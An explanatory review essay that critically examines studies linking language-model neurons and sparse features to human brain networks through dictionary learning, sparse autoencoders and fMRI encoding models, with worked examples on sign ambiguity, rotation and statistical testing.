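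A share of 99% is surprisingly high, so the test behind it matters. Liu and colleagues used 5,000 randomizations to see how often shuffled data produce a correlation as high as the real one. They required p < 0.01 for the neurons and corrected for the number of tests, but they don't specify what they shuffled, which could affect the result. Convolution with the blood-response curve makes time courses smooth, and smooth curves match each other by chance more easily than jagged ones. If all 270 values in a time course were independent, two unrelated time courses would typically have a correlation of about 0.06, positive or negative. By a rough estimate, 270 smoothed values carry only as much information as 70 independent ones, which doubles the typical correlation to 0.12. The best match among 128 unrelated networks would then have a correlation of about 0.3, and the best among 9,216 unrelated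 neurons about 0.4.

If Liu and colleagues shuffled individual volumes, they removed this smoothness from the shuffled data only, so most neurons could have passed the test even if they were unrelated to the brain. My numbers would be too high if many neurons resemble each other and too low if the curves were already smooth before the convolution.

Still, they are close enough to the observed 0.44 that the percentages are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues themselves write that a strong control is still necessary, such as brain recordings of people listening to a shuffled story.

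Liu and colleagues also tried to interpret the matches by labelling each neuron with the most common combination of parts of speech among the token pairs with the highest query-key products. In "Pie Man", more neurons had labels such as determiner and noun, and the brain network with the most matches covered Broca's area, a core language region, along with areas that are active in reading. In "Shapes", more neurons had labels with pronouns and punctuation, and the network with the most matches combined the working memory, salience and default mode networks. They suggest that the first network deals with words and concepts and the second follows context as it develops.

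This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one network per text, and they proposed it after seeing the results. It also raises a problem for the idea of fixed groups. BERT and the 128 maps were the same for both texts, so at least some neurons must have changed networks when the text changed.

*Fine-grained artificial neurons in audio-transformers for disentangling neural auditory encoding* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) soon extended the approach to sound, using similarly fine-grained neurons. Sun and colleagues cite it as one of several studies that found alignment between models and the brain's responses to sound.

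### How an atom connects neurons to a brain map

Sun and colleagues worked in the opposite order, first learning a model's 64 atoms and then looking for them in the brain. R², the share of a signal's variance that the reconstruction accounts for, averaged 0.60 for BERT's neurons and 0.50 for those of each Llama model. They think BERT's average is higher because BERT has far fewer neurons and so probably fewer different response patterns.

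Sun and colleagues then fitted an encoding model for every voxel. They used the dictionary-learning objective but kept the atoms fixed, so each voxel's time course becomes a sparse weighted sum of the 64 atoms. For this step they set λ to 0.08. Since they scaled the voxels to length 1, an atom may need a correlation of only about 0.08 with a voxel to get a nonzero coefficient. They fitted each listener separately, which gives 59 coefficients for every combination of atom and voxel.

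A t-test then shows whether these coefficients are consistent across listeners. It computes

t = ā / (s / √59)

where ā is the mean of the 59 coefficients and s is their standard deviation. Sun and colleagues keep the voxels with a large enough t, after a correction that limits the share of false positives among them. These voxels form the atom's brain map. Positive coefficients count as activation and negative ones as deactivation.

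With 59 listeners, a mean of only 0.4 standard deviations gives a t of about 3. The map therefore shows where an atom contributes reliably, even if the contribution is tiny.

To label the maps, Sun and colleagues measured their overlap with the 17 brain networks in a standard atlas, using the Dice coefficient. This is twice the number of voxels a map and a network share, divided by the sum of their voxel counts. If a map has 3,000 voxels, a network has 2,000, and they share 1,000, the coefficient is 2 × 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.4.

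For example, atom 9 of Llama 3-8B has both a group of neurons and a brain map, in which the language and salience networks are active and the lateral visual cortex is deactivated. (Groups in this model average 2,048 neurons.) Sun and colleagues infer that the group is related to this combination of brain networks because both follow atom 9.

However, two curves can each resemble a third without resembling each other. Suppose atom 9 has a correlation of 0.71 with a neuron, which accounts for half of the neuron's variance, and a correlation of 0.4 with a voxel in the language network. The correlation between the neuron and the voxel could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.93. Sun and colleagues could have checked this by correlating the neurons in each group with the voxels in its map. The 2023 study of BERT avoided this problem because it compared neurons with brain networks directly.

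The maps do make a decent case for the view. The models had only ever processed text, yet many of their atoms pick out the language network and the default mode network, which other studies link to following a story over longer stretches. The sensorimotor and limbic networks appear much less often. Most maps combine several networks, as we would expect if networks cooperate in understanding language, and the pattern of frequent and rare networks is similar in all four models. The best-fitting voxels are also in regions where earlier encoding models did well, including the temporal lobes and the angular gyrus. (Sun and colleagues measured the fit on the same recordings they had used for fitting.)

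However, the auditory cortex is also among the networks that often match the atoms, even though none of the models received audio. This match must come from something the text and sound share, perhaps the speed of speech or the pauses between sentences. That makes matches elsewhere in the brain harder to interpret, since the language network could respond to some of the same features.

### From BERT to Llama 3

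Sun and colleagues also conclude that the organization becomes more brain-like as models improve. They found more maps with identical network labels in the more advanced models, and Llama 3's maps involved fewer networks overall. They take this as a sign of a more compact organization.

For a closer look, they chose a combination of labels that occurs in all four models, with the lateral visual cortex active and the language network deactivated. They then correlated the time courses of the atoms with these labels:

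| Model | Atoms | Pairs of atoms | Standard deviation of the correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5 | 10 | 0.2141 |
| Llama 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.1765 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 15 | 0.1603 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.0233 |

The standard deviation falls from each model to the next, and Llama 3 also has the highest average correlation, 0.236. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a better balance between diverse behavior and consistent specialization.

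But Llama 3's figure comes from three correlations among three atoms. If the true spread were the same as in Llama 2, three independent values would still be this close together only about 2% of the time. However, the three values aren't independent, and this was one of several combinations of labels they could have examined. Without Llama 3, the decline is much smaller and covers three models with 6 to 15 pairs each.

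Arbitrary signs also affect which atoms are selected. Flipping the sign of atom 9 of Llama 3 gives a map with an active visual cortex and a deactivated language network, which is the contrast that Sun and colleagues selected for. The salience networks would be deactivated too, so the atom's full set of labels might still differ. An arbitrary sign can therefore determine whether an atom is in the comparison, and with only three atoms, one more could change the result considerably.

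I'm also not sure what result would have counted against the claim.

An average correlation of 0.236 is fairly low. It is interpreted here as balance because the atoms are similar but not identical, though a higher value could have been interpreted as consistency and a lower one as diversity.

Sun and colleagues add that the neurons of Llama 3's three atoms are distributed similarly across the layers and concentrated in the deeper ones. They connect this with evidence that the brain represents visual imagery at a high level of the language hierarchy. The story "Shapes" fits this idea well because it uses moving geometric figures to tell of a boy who dreams about a monster. But the comparison again involves only three pairs, and they didn't test whether these neurons respond to visual passages.

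They acknowledge that they used the same number of atoms for all models despite the very different numbers of neurons, examined the link between neurons and brain networks for only a few atoms, and had recordings from only one story. They suggest repeating the analysis with more brain data and with models for other kinds of input.

### Film clips, CLIP and METER

Ren and colleagues at Northwest University, a different university in Xi'an, took up the last suggestion in 2025. They used brain recordings of 184 people watching short film clips and studied two models that handle both pictures and text. CLIP processes the two separately and learns to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. METER has layers that mix information from both. They compared these models with ViT, which handles only pictures, and RoBERTa, which handles only text. The text models received written descriptions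 of the scenes.

Ren and colleagues' method is close to that of Sun and colleagues, but it uses query-key neurons and 128 atoms for each model or branch. The atoms reconstructed the neurons with a median R² above 0.95. A better fit than in the Llama models is expected, because those had 2,048 neurons per atom and these had between 36 and 72. The median R² for voxels was about 0.6 to 0.7. CLIP's text branch fitted the brain data significantly better than RoBERTa did, which Ren and colleagues attribute to CLIP's training on pictures as well as text. But the two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures.

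Ren and colleagues then counted how many maps involved each of 17 brain networks, using a cutoff of 0.7 for the Dice coefficient. This cutoff is strict, since a map that covered exactly two networks of equal size would score only 0.67 with each. The measure can therefore detect several networks in one map only if it compares separate regions of the map, as they describe doing. ViT's atoms mostly matched the visual cortex, and RoBERTa's mostly matched the language network. CLIP's two branches showed the same division, while METER's two branches had similar maps.

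This is perhaps the most convincing result in the study, because the maps change sensibly with the architecture. A simple explanation is that METER's branches exchange information, so their neurons should have more similar time courses, which give similar brain maps. We can accept that the method detects this exchange without concluding that METER integrates sight and language the way a brain does.

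The claim about redundancy is weaker. Ren and colleagues found that several atoms often map to the same brain region, and that these atoms have correlated time courses and neurons distributed similarly across layers. They compare this to the brain's ability to keep working when one part fails. But a dictionary with more atoms than necessary will usually contain similar ones, and they didn't test whether the model still works after a group of neurons is removed.

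Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tested the link between models and voxels more strictly in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. They used brain recordings from eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each, and predicted the responses from sparse features, which are learned combinations of a model's activations. They chose the features and fitted the regression on four fifths of the sentences, then measured the fit on the rest. As a control, they also predicted the responses using features from the wrong sentences. The correctly matched features did better, and about 18 per voxel predicted the responses nearly as well as the model's full activations.

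Sparse patterns from a language model can predict brain activity on new sentences, which supports part of the view. But Lepori and colleagues also included surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words are under the model. For voxels that respond strongly to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted activity as well as surprisal and the features together. These voxels match the model because both respond to unexpected words, which one number per sentence captures. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues included surprisal in their encoding models, so an atom that correlated with surprisal could produce a convincing map of language regions.

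### Atoms with opposite brain maps

Both dictionary-learning studies present pairs of atoms with opposite brain maps as another parallel between models and brains. In one pair from Llama 3, Sun and colleagues found opposite activity in the language network, the frontoparietal network and the lateral visual cortex. Layers with many neurons for one atom also had few for the other. A second pair had opposite activity in two visual networks and a memory network, but the two atoms' neurons were distributed similarly across layers.

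Ren and colleagues describe two pairs of atoms with opposite maps. The neurons of atom 8 are mostly in deeper layers, while those of atom 10 are mostly in earlier and middle ones. From this pair, the researchers conclude that a model's layers directly influence whether brain regions are activated or deactivated. But the neurons of atoms 44 and 116 are in nearly the same layers, so the researchers conclude that there must be other mechanisms too.

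These conclusions fail if the signs are arbitrary, as they are in standard dictionary learning. If we flip the sign of atom 10, atoms 8 and 10 activate the same regions, but the flip doesn't change which layers their neurons are in if neurons are assigned to atoms by absolute size. The data therefore support the claim that similar maps go with opposite layers just as well as the claim that opposite maps do.

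Neither study mentions requiring the neurons' coefficients to be non-negative. Without that constraint, a map is only informative together with its atom's time course. If two atoms have opposite maps and opposite time courses, they are probably one pattern that the dictionary contains twice, once with its sign flipped. The opposite maps would then need no explanation in terms of layers. Reporting the correlation between the two time courses would settle this for each pair.

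Even if the signs were meaningful, two examples per study wouldn't establish a rule. A dictionary of 64 atoms has 2,016 pairs and one of 128 has 8,128, and the two examples in each study point opposite ways.

### Networks in unrelated models and groups found through tasks

The later studies from Northwestern Polytechnical mostly leave out the brain recordings. In their 2025 study of key neurons, Liu and colleagues use ICA alone to look for functional networks in language models, and test the effect of masking them. The *FNF* paper, which uses functional networks to detect whether one model is a copy of another, is more relevant to the question of brain-like groups.

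If groups in every model corresponded to the same human brain networks, groups in different models should also correspond to each other. In *FNF*, Liu and colleagues extracted 64 networks from each model and correlated their activity on the same texts. They scored two models by the correlation between their best-matching networks, out of 4,096 possible pairs. Llama 2 scored 0.95 with its chat version and 0.83 with a descendant trained on another 700 billion tokens. But it scored only 0.30 with Amber and 0.21 with OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture but which other developers trained from scratch on different data. Liu and colleagues call independently trained models different "neural species".

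This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 finding that BERT and three Llama models engage the same brain networks in similar ways. One possible explanation is that Sun and colleagues averaged and smoothed the time courses before comparing them, which removes the word-by-word detail in which models may differ most. The *FNF* scores may also be too low, because neurons with opposite signs can cancel out in a network's plain average. Which ones cancel depends partly on chance during training. Related models share these chance outcomes, so their averages would still match, but two unrelated models could have similar networks with different averages.

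The best recent support for brain-like groups comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method, sorting neurons by the tasks they contribute to. The researchers ran 46 tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered four areas (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning), each of which relies on a different network in the human brain, according to earlier research.

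Each task consists of pairs of almost identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every neuron in the feed-forward blocks, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by how strongly a small change in that activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to getting the answer right. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared these sets between tasks.

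The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same area and 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap alone and nearly recovered the four areas. Replacing the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5% on tasks in other areas.

GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. This gives some support to the idea that more capable models are more organized, and the contrast is much clearer than between Llama 2 and Llama 3. But the result may partly reflect the method, since a model that can't solve a problem has no successful computation for the method to find.

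These groups differ from the ones that dictionary learning looks for. An overlap of 12.9% means most of the top neurons for one task weren't top neurons for another task in the same area, so the groups are loose. The neurons for all four areas were mostly in the middle and late layers, although language also had some in early layers. Groups with different functions can therefore have similar distributions across layers, so those distributions are a poor guide to function in the studies of Sun and Ren.

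Most importantly, Han and colleagues never grouped neurons by their time courses. Two neurons that both help with arithmetic could respond to different tokens, one to the digits and the other to the equals sign. Their time courses over a text would then have little in common, and a dictionary could easily put them in different groups. It could also group a neuron that matters for arithmetic with one that only responds to the same digits.

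## The view that the unit is a combination of neurons active on particular inputs

Sorting neurons into groups makes the most sense if each neuron has one role, or only a few. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, think neurons usually have many roles. A neuron that responds to digits might also respond to dates and closing brackets, so its activity over a text would peak at unrelated places. These researchers look for features instead. A feature is a weighted combination of neurons that is active on only a few inputs, ideally inputs with something recognizable in common.

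Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the basic idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how a network can spread its representation of a concept over several units. Superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, is newer.

A small example shows how two neurons could represent three concepts. Suppose the concepts produce the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spaced at equal angles. To check for a concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the current activations with that concept's arrow. If only the second concept is present, its dot product is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so the layer can identify it by ignoring negative values. If the first two are present together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for each of them and −1 for the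 third. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the layer can't detect any of them. The method therefore works only when few concepts occur at once, and neuron 1 is active, positively or negatively, for all three.

If transformers do this, sparsity should also help us undo it. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* supports this with a theoretical argument that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features only up to linear mixing, and that sparse coding can then separate the mixture.

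### Few atoms per neuron or few features per token

Researchers who look for features factorize the same matrix, X ≈ DA, but put the sparsity penalty on a different factor. Each of the k components has a column in D, which gives its activity at each token, and a row in A, which gives each neuron's weight in it. Sun and colleagues' 2024 study penalizes A, so each neuron uses few components, and the columns of D are the atoms. Researchers who look for features penalize D instead, so each token uses few components, and the rows of A are the features. Both groups call this dictionary learning, although the dictionary contains time courses in Sun and colleagues' study and combinations of neurons in the search for features.

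Here is an invented example with three tokens and four neurons:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Friday | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Two components can reproduce this matrix exactly, in either of these ways (ignoring the limit on atom length, which would only rescale the numbers):

| | Few atoms per neuron | Few features per token |
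|---|---|---|
| Columns of D | (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) |
| Rows of A | (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 3) |

When each neuron uses only a few atoms, neurons 1 and 2 form one group and neurons 3 and 4 form another, but both atoms are active at every token. When each token uses only a few features, "Monday" and "Friday" share a feature for days and "Paris" has a feature for cities, but every neuron takes part in both features.

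We can't tell from the fit which description is better. *Sparse component analysis* (2026), a paper on recordings of nerve cells, explains the general reason. We can rotate the components and rotate the decoder back without changing the reconstruction. Without a penalty, the same is true of any invertible k × k matrix M, because (DM)(M⁻¹A) = DA. In the example, the M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) turns the second D into the first. We can single out one description only by requiring sparsity, and which one we get depends on which matrix we require to be sparse.

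There is a decent argument for treating the unit as a combination of neurons active on particular tokens. A feed-forward block receives all the values at one token together, so it can respond to a combination of neurons. No part of the model receives one neuron's values across a whole story. Attention does bring in earlier tokens, but as vectors with a value for every dimension. On the other hand, the weights belong to neurons and stay the same from token to token, so dividing up the model itself, for instance to prune it, requires dividing the neurons.

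The two demands also need different data. Averaging over fMRI volumes and convolving with the blood-response curve both blur the data in time, which multiplies X from the left by some matrix B. If X = DA, then BX = (BD)A, so A keeps all its zeros while those in D become nonzero. If we average "Friday" and "Paris" into one time step, that step uses both features, but neurons 1 and 2 still have the same shape. Sun and colleagues could therefore smooth their recordings before learning the atoms, whereas a search for features has to start from individual tokens.

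### Rotating the neurons

We can also rotate the neurons themselves, so that each new neuron is a mixture of old ones. This replaces X with XR, where R is an n × n rotation matrix. The factorization becomes XR ≈ D(AR), with the same squared error as before, because rotations preserve lengths. A method without a sparsity penalty on A would therefore fit the rotated neurons as well as the original ones.

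Rotation does not preserve the groups, however. Rotating neurons 1 and 3 in the example by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The coefficients change from (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each neuron uses one atom, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), where each uses both atoms equally, so no rule can sensibly assign the new neurons to groups. A rotation that mixes thousands of neurons would leave hardly any zeros in A.

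D hasn't changed, so "Monday" still uses only the feature for days. The feature's numbers change from (2, 4, 1, 1) to (2.12, 4, −0.71, 1), but they describe the same direction in new coordinates. A method that penalizes only D finds the same features whichever axes we call neurons, whereas grouping neurons depends on that choice.

That is a serious problem for studies that count output dimensions as neurons. As with the earlier sign reversal, we could rotate a Llama model's residual stream by rotating everything that writes to or reads from it. This works because rotation preserves a vector's length, and Llama's normalization depends only on that length, apart from scales that we can move into the next matrix. The rotated model would make the same predictions, but dictionary learning would put its neurons in different groups. So what the model computes can't by itself determine the groups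 in Sun and colleagues' study.

The groups could still reflect something about training. Common training algorithms adjust the step size for each weight separately, which may favor some axes over others. We could test this by rotating X at random, learning a new dictionary, and comparing how sparse the coefficients are at the same quality of fit. Much sparser coefficients on the original axes would be good evidence that the groups aren't arbitrary.

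Some of the brain results depend less on the choice of neuron basis than the groups do. Rotating the neurons doesn't change the span of the model's time courses, so a regression on all of them would predict voxels equally well. But the penalty also influences which time courses within that span become atoms, so the individual atoms and their brain maps could change.

The query-key neurons in the 2023 study of BERT have the same weakness. Rotating a head's queries and keys in the same way changes the products at the 64 separate positions, but every dot product stays the same, and so does the attention. Hidden units don't have this weakness because they form a privileged basis, so they are better for finding groups of neurons.

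### Sparse autoencoders

Most work on features uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn features from the vectors at individual tokens. In the version that Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, trained on the residual stream, an encoder and a decoder compute

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_d

Here x is the vector at one token, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f contains the activity of every feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

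‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f|

This is the familiar objective with the penalty on the tokens' side. Mairal and colleagues' algorithm solves an optimization problem for each column of data, but the encoder computes the coefficients in one step, so it can handle much larger datasets. Guo and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens and learned 16,384 features per layer for GPT-2 XL, whose vectors have 1,600 numbers, and 32,768 per layer for Llama 3.1 8B. About 50 features were active at a time, and the reconstructions had an R² of at least 0.95.

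By mid-2024, researchers had scaled the method to models with billions of parameters, and it is still prominent in 2026. But the survey by Barez and colleagues lists many known problems with it. Some features never activate, others are duplicates, and retraining can produce different features. A feature can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, or fail to activate on some of its inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. So a sparse autoencoder's features aren't simply the concepts the model uses, even if many of them are easy to label.

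Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, add that sparse autoencoders often do poorly in tests that intervene on the model. They also object that sparse autoencoders learn their directions from scratch, so the features aren't explicitly linked to the neurons that produce them.

### Features made from a few hidden units

Shafran and colleagues' alternative is closer to grouping neurons than most work on features is. They record the activations of one feed-forward block's hidden units in a matrix X, with a row per neuron and a column per token, and factorize it with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. In the notation used here, X ≈ DA, where A has no negative entries. A feature can give a neuron a negative weight, but features can only be added, not subtracted, to reconstruct a token's activations. X can also contain negative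 values, which ordinary non-negative factorization can't handle well.

The algorithm alternates between finding A by least squares with D fixed and updating D with A fixed. The update multiplies each entry of D by a non-negative factor, so no entry can change sign. In each round, the algorithm also keeps only the 1% of neurons with the largest absolute weights in each feature and sets the other weights to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves about 143 of the 14,336 hidden units in each feature. Multiplying a feature by W_out gives its effect on the residual stream.

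This adds a third kind of sparsity, in which each feature contains few neurons. This nearly implies that each neuron belongs to few features too. If each feature contains 1% of the neurons, the average neuron belongs to one feature when there are 100 features and to four when there are 400. Individual neurons can still belong to many features or to none. The method also avoids the problem with rotation because it groups hidden units.

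Shafran and colleagues learned 100 to 400 features per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, where they kept 5% of the neurons. They used 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts, which is far less text than is usual for sparse autoencoders.

The first test, concept detection, asks whether a feature responds to its supposed concept in new text. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the inputs that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and the activations at any token. The score is

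S = log(mean similarity for fitting sentences / mean similarity for neutral sentences)

In the layers shown, more than three quarters of the features scored above zero. With 100 features, the average scores for Llama were 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 2.99 means a ratio of about 20, and 0.48 means a ratio of about 1.6. The scores were similar to or better than those of public sparse autoencoders, and clearly higher than those of sparse autoencoders with 100 features trained on the same sentences.

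The second test was steering. They amplified one feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that". They tried seven strengths with both signs, generated eight continuations for each, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. They scored each feature by its best setting. The factorization beat the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from those for sentences about the concept.

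The absolute scores are low, though. The combined score for concept and fluency in Llama was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23, even though every feature was judged at its best setting. For later layers, the description also came from the tokens the feature promotes most, so it is less surprising that amplifying the feature produces matching text. This applies to all the methods, so it doesn't explain why the factorization did better.

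The comparison with public sparse autoencoders is also a bit uneven. Their 100 features were a random sample from much larger dictionaries, while the factorization's features came from sentences about 20 clear concepts, which may be easier to steer towards. The sparse autoencoders trained on the same sentences avoid this problem, but Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and found them hard to train on so little data. I think the results are good evidence that small groups of hidden units can carry a concept, and weaker evidence that this method is better in general.

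The most interesting result for grouping neurons concerns the days of the week. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these sets separately and measured the change in the logits of the seven days, the scores that the model turns into probabilities:

| Amplified neurons | Own day | Other days |
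|---|---|---|
| Only in Monday's feature | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Only in Tuesday's | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only in Wednesday's | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Only in Thursday's | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only in Friday's | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Only in Saturday's | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Only in Sunday's | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

The shared neurons promote weekdays in general, and the others mostly pick out one day and suppress the rest. Tuesday's neurons work mainly by suppression.

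Both kinds of sparsity can describe this arrangement. Dictionary learning on time courses could use one atom that peaks at every day and seven atoms that each peak at one day. Each neuron would need only one atom, but "Monday" would need two. With features, "Monday" needs only its own feature, but each shared neuron belongs to all seven day features. Assigning each neuron to the feature where it has the largest weight would scatter the shared neurons over seven groups and lose the most general part of the structure. The time-course description seems at least as good here.

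Shafran and colleagues also looked for such hierarchies beyond weekdays. They factorized the features again into fewer, broader ones and checked whether each broad feature promotes the same tokens as the narrower ones it combines. In Llama, on average, 46% of the tokens that the narrow features promoted most were among the broad feature's top 50, compared with 5% for randomly paired features. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

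### Predicting brain activity from features

Features also offer a different way to connect models and brains. A feature comes with a rule for computing its activity on any text, which makes it natural to test predictions on text that wasn't used for fitting. A time-course atom is a curve for one story, so we have to go back to the neurons to use it on another.

*Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) addresses a problem with ordinary encoding models. When the directions for different concepts overlap in a dense vector, different combinations of concepts can give identical predictions, so the regression weights don't show which concept a voxel responds to. Zeng and Gallant turn word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words, into a longer list of sparse, non-negative "concept atoms". (These atoms are features in the sense used here, not time courses.) On brain recordings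 of people listening to stories, the atoms predicted activity as well as the dense vectors did. They also let Zeng and Gallant separate overlapping brain maps for time, space and number.

Lepori and colleagues instead used features from Gemma 2 2B's internal states, which depend on context. These features predicted the responses better than Zeng and Gallant's 1,000 concept atoms. They mainly used a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which learns nested sets of features. The first set must give a rough reconstruction on its own, and each later set adds finer detail.

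The first 128 features, 0.4% of the total, predicted activity in language regions better than the other 30,000-plus combined. They include features for scenes, people and emotional speech. A scene feature was selected in 156 of 160 voxels that respond to abstract sentences, where more scene content went with less activity. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain's responses match the model's general features rather than its idiosyncratic ones. They add that this could partly be because a voxel combines hundreds of thousands of nerve cells and might miss finer detail.

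One of the two features selected most often responds only to the first token of a text, so not every useful feature is about meaning. Lepori and colleagues averaged feature activity over all tokens in a sentence, which makes a single active token count for more in a sentence with fewer tokens. Since all their sentences had the same number of words, this feature probably measures how many rare words the tokenizer had to split. That may well affect the brain, but a large weight for this feature in a voxel doesn't show that the voxel represents a concept.

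Lepori and colleagues' selection kept an average of 18 features per voxel, but it kept a comparable number of dimensions when they ran it on the raw residual stream. The low average is therefore not good evidence that the brain and the model share a sparse code. The advantage of features over raw dimensions is that people can often tell what a feature responds to.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. GPT-4 sorted their features into types, and two annotators checked them. The features for meaning, used alone, gave a correlation of 0.285 with brain activity, 94% of the best performance. The part of the activations that the sparse autoencoders didn't reconstruct gave only 0.031, so the autoencoders probably lost little that helps predict brain activity.

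### Grouping features across layers

Researchers who prefer whole groups can reasonably reply that most sparse autoencoders, like Shafran and colleagues' factorization, describe one layer at a time. A list of 32,768 features for layer 12 doesn't show which of them work together, or which features in layer 20 build on them. Sun and colleagues' matrix contains all the layers, so an atom can connect neurons in distant layers.

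In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that work on neurons, circuits and sparse features is too local to explain how the parts of a model form larger systems. (This Sun is not the one behind the 2024 study.) They cluster features from sparse autoencoders, rather than neurons, by how the features respond to a wide range of tasks. This gives 270 groups, called parcels after the parcels in brain atlases. One parcel, labelled "Contradiction Analysis", contains features from layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15.

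This combination is promising because it avoids the problem with rotation. The units are directions that a sparse autoencoder found, so it doesn't matter which axes we call neurons. The groups can still span many layers.

The parcels are fairly coherent. The texts that activate a parcel most had an average similarity of 0.638 to each other and 0.433 to texts from other parcels. Sun, Lu and colleagues chose the number of parcels with a score that combines the quality of the clusters, the quality of their descriptions and how little they overlap in function. They tried between 10 and 300 parcels, and the best value was close to the upper end of that range, so testing more parcels would be useful. They also changed the activity of parcels and found that the model's outputs shifted in line with the labels, evidence that most studies of time courses lack.

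When used to predict brain activity in people listening to stories, the parcels reached an average correlation of 0.407 in ten language-related regions, compared with 0.367 for the best baseline built from a language model's activations and 0.219 for BERT. The improvement suggests that grouping keeps the information relevant to brain activity, and may make it easier for a regression to use. However, parcels pool features from many layers, and that alone could improve predictions. A comparison with random groups of the same features would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of groups.

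Features may also explain why groups of neurons match so poorly between unrelated models. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, argue that two models can represent the same features with different combinations of neurons, which makes them look less alike than they are. Replacing the neurons with sparse features typically raised the measured similarity in toy models, with similar increases in vision models. Such differences in how neurons combine could explain some of the low scores between Llama 2 and independently trained models in the *FNF* paper. Sun, Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since matched parcels from two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B had much more similar activity than random ones.

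Still, a group that spans several layers isn't necessarily a system of cooperating parts. The residual stream carries information forward, so a direction that layer 4 writes can persist through layers 5, 6 and 7. Sparse autoencoders trained on those layers would each find a feature for it, and the features would respond to the same tasks. Clustering would then put these features in one parcel even if layer 4 had done all the computation.

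## The view that the patterns are summaries and do not show function

A more modest view is that atoms only summarize the recordings. Sixty-four curves are much easier to look at than 131,072, and they may suggest what some of the neurons do. But each suggestion needs a separate test before anyone accepts it.

The main argument for this view is that a factorization uses only the matrix X, which has no information about how the model uses the neurons' values. If the W_out rows for some of the hidden neurons in a feed-forward block are set to zero, those neurons no longer contribute to the model's predictions. Their time courses on a given text stay the same, because they depend only on the vectors that enter the block. Dictionary learning on this layer would therefore find the same atoms and put the disconnected neurons in the same groups.

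### Pronouns and positions in Ecco

People use the factorization in Alammar's software library Ecco as a summary. Ecco applies non-negative matrix factorization to the hidden units, with ten components by default. Its documentation, *NMF*, describes the result only as "a glimpse" of the underlying patterns.

In the main example, Alammar recorded the activations of a model's first layer on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* and decomposed them into ten factors. One factor was most active at pronouns. Others were active mainly at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which Alammar takes as a sign that some neurons are sensitive to a token's position.

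Both interpretations are plausible, but so are others. The novel has a first-person narrator, so the pronoun factor might respond mostly to the word "I". The factor for the middle of the passage might respond to a topic that comes up there. We could check the second possibility by moving the middle paragraph to the start and seeing whether the factor's activity moves with it.

Alammar writes only that the factor "seems to correlate with pronouns". The paper also endorses an earlier warning by Leavitt and Morcos that visualization helps build intuitions, but researchers should then form falsifiable hypotheses.

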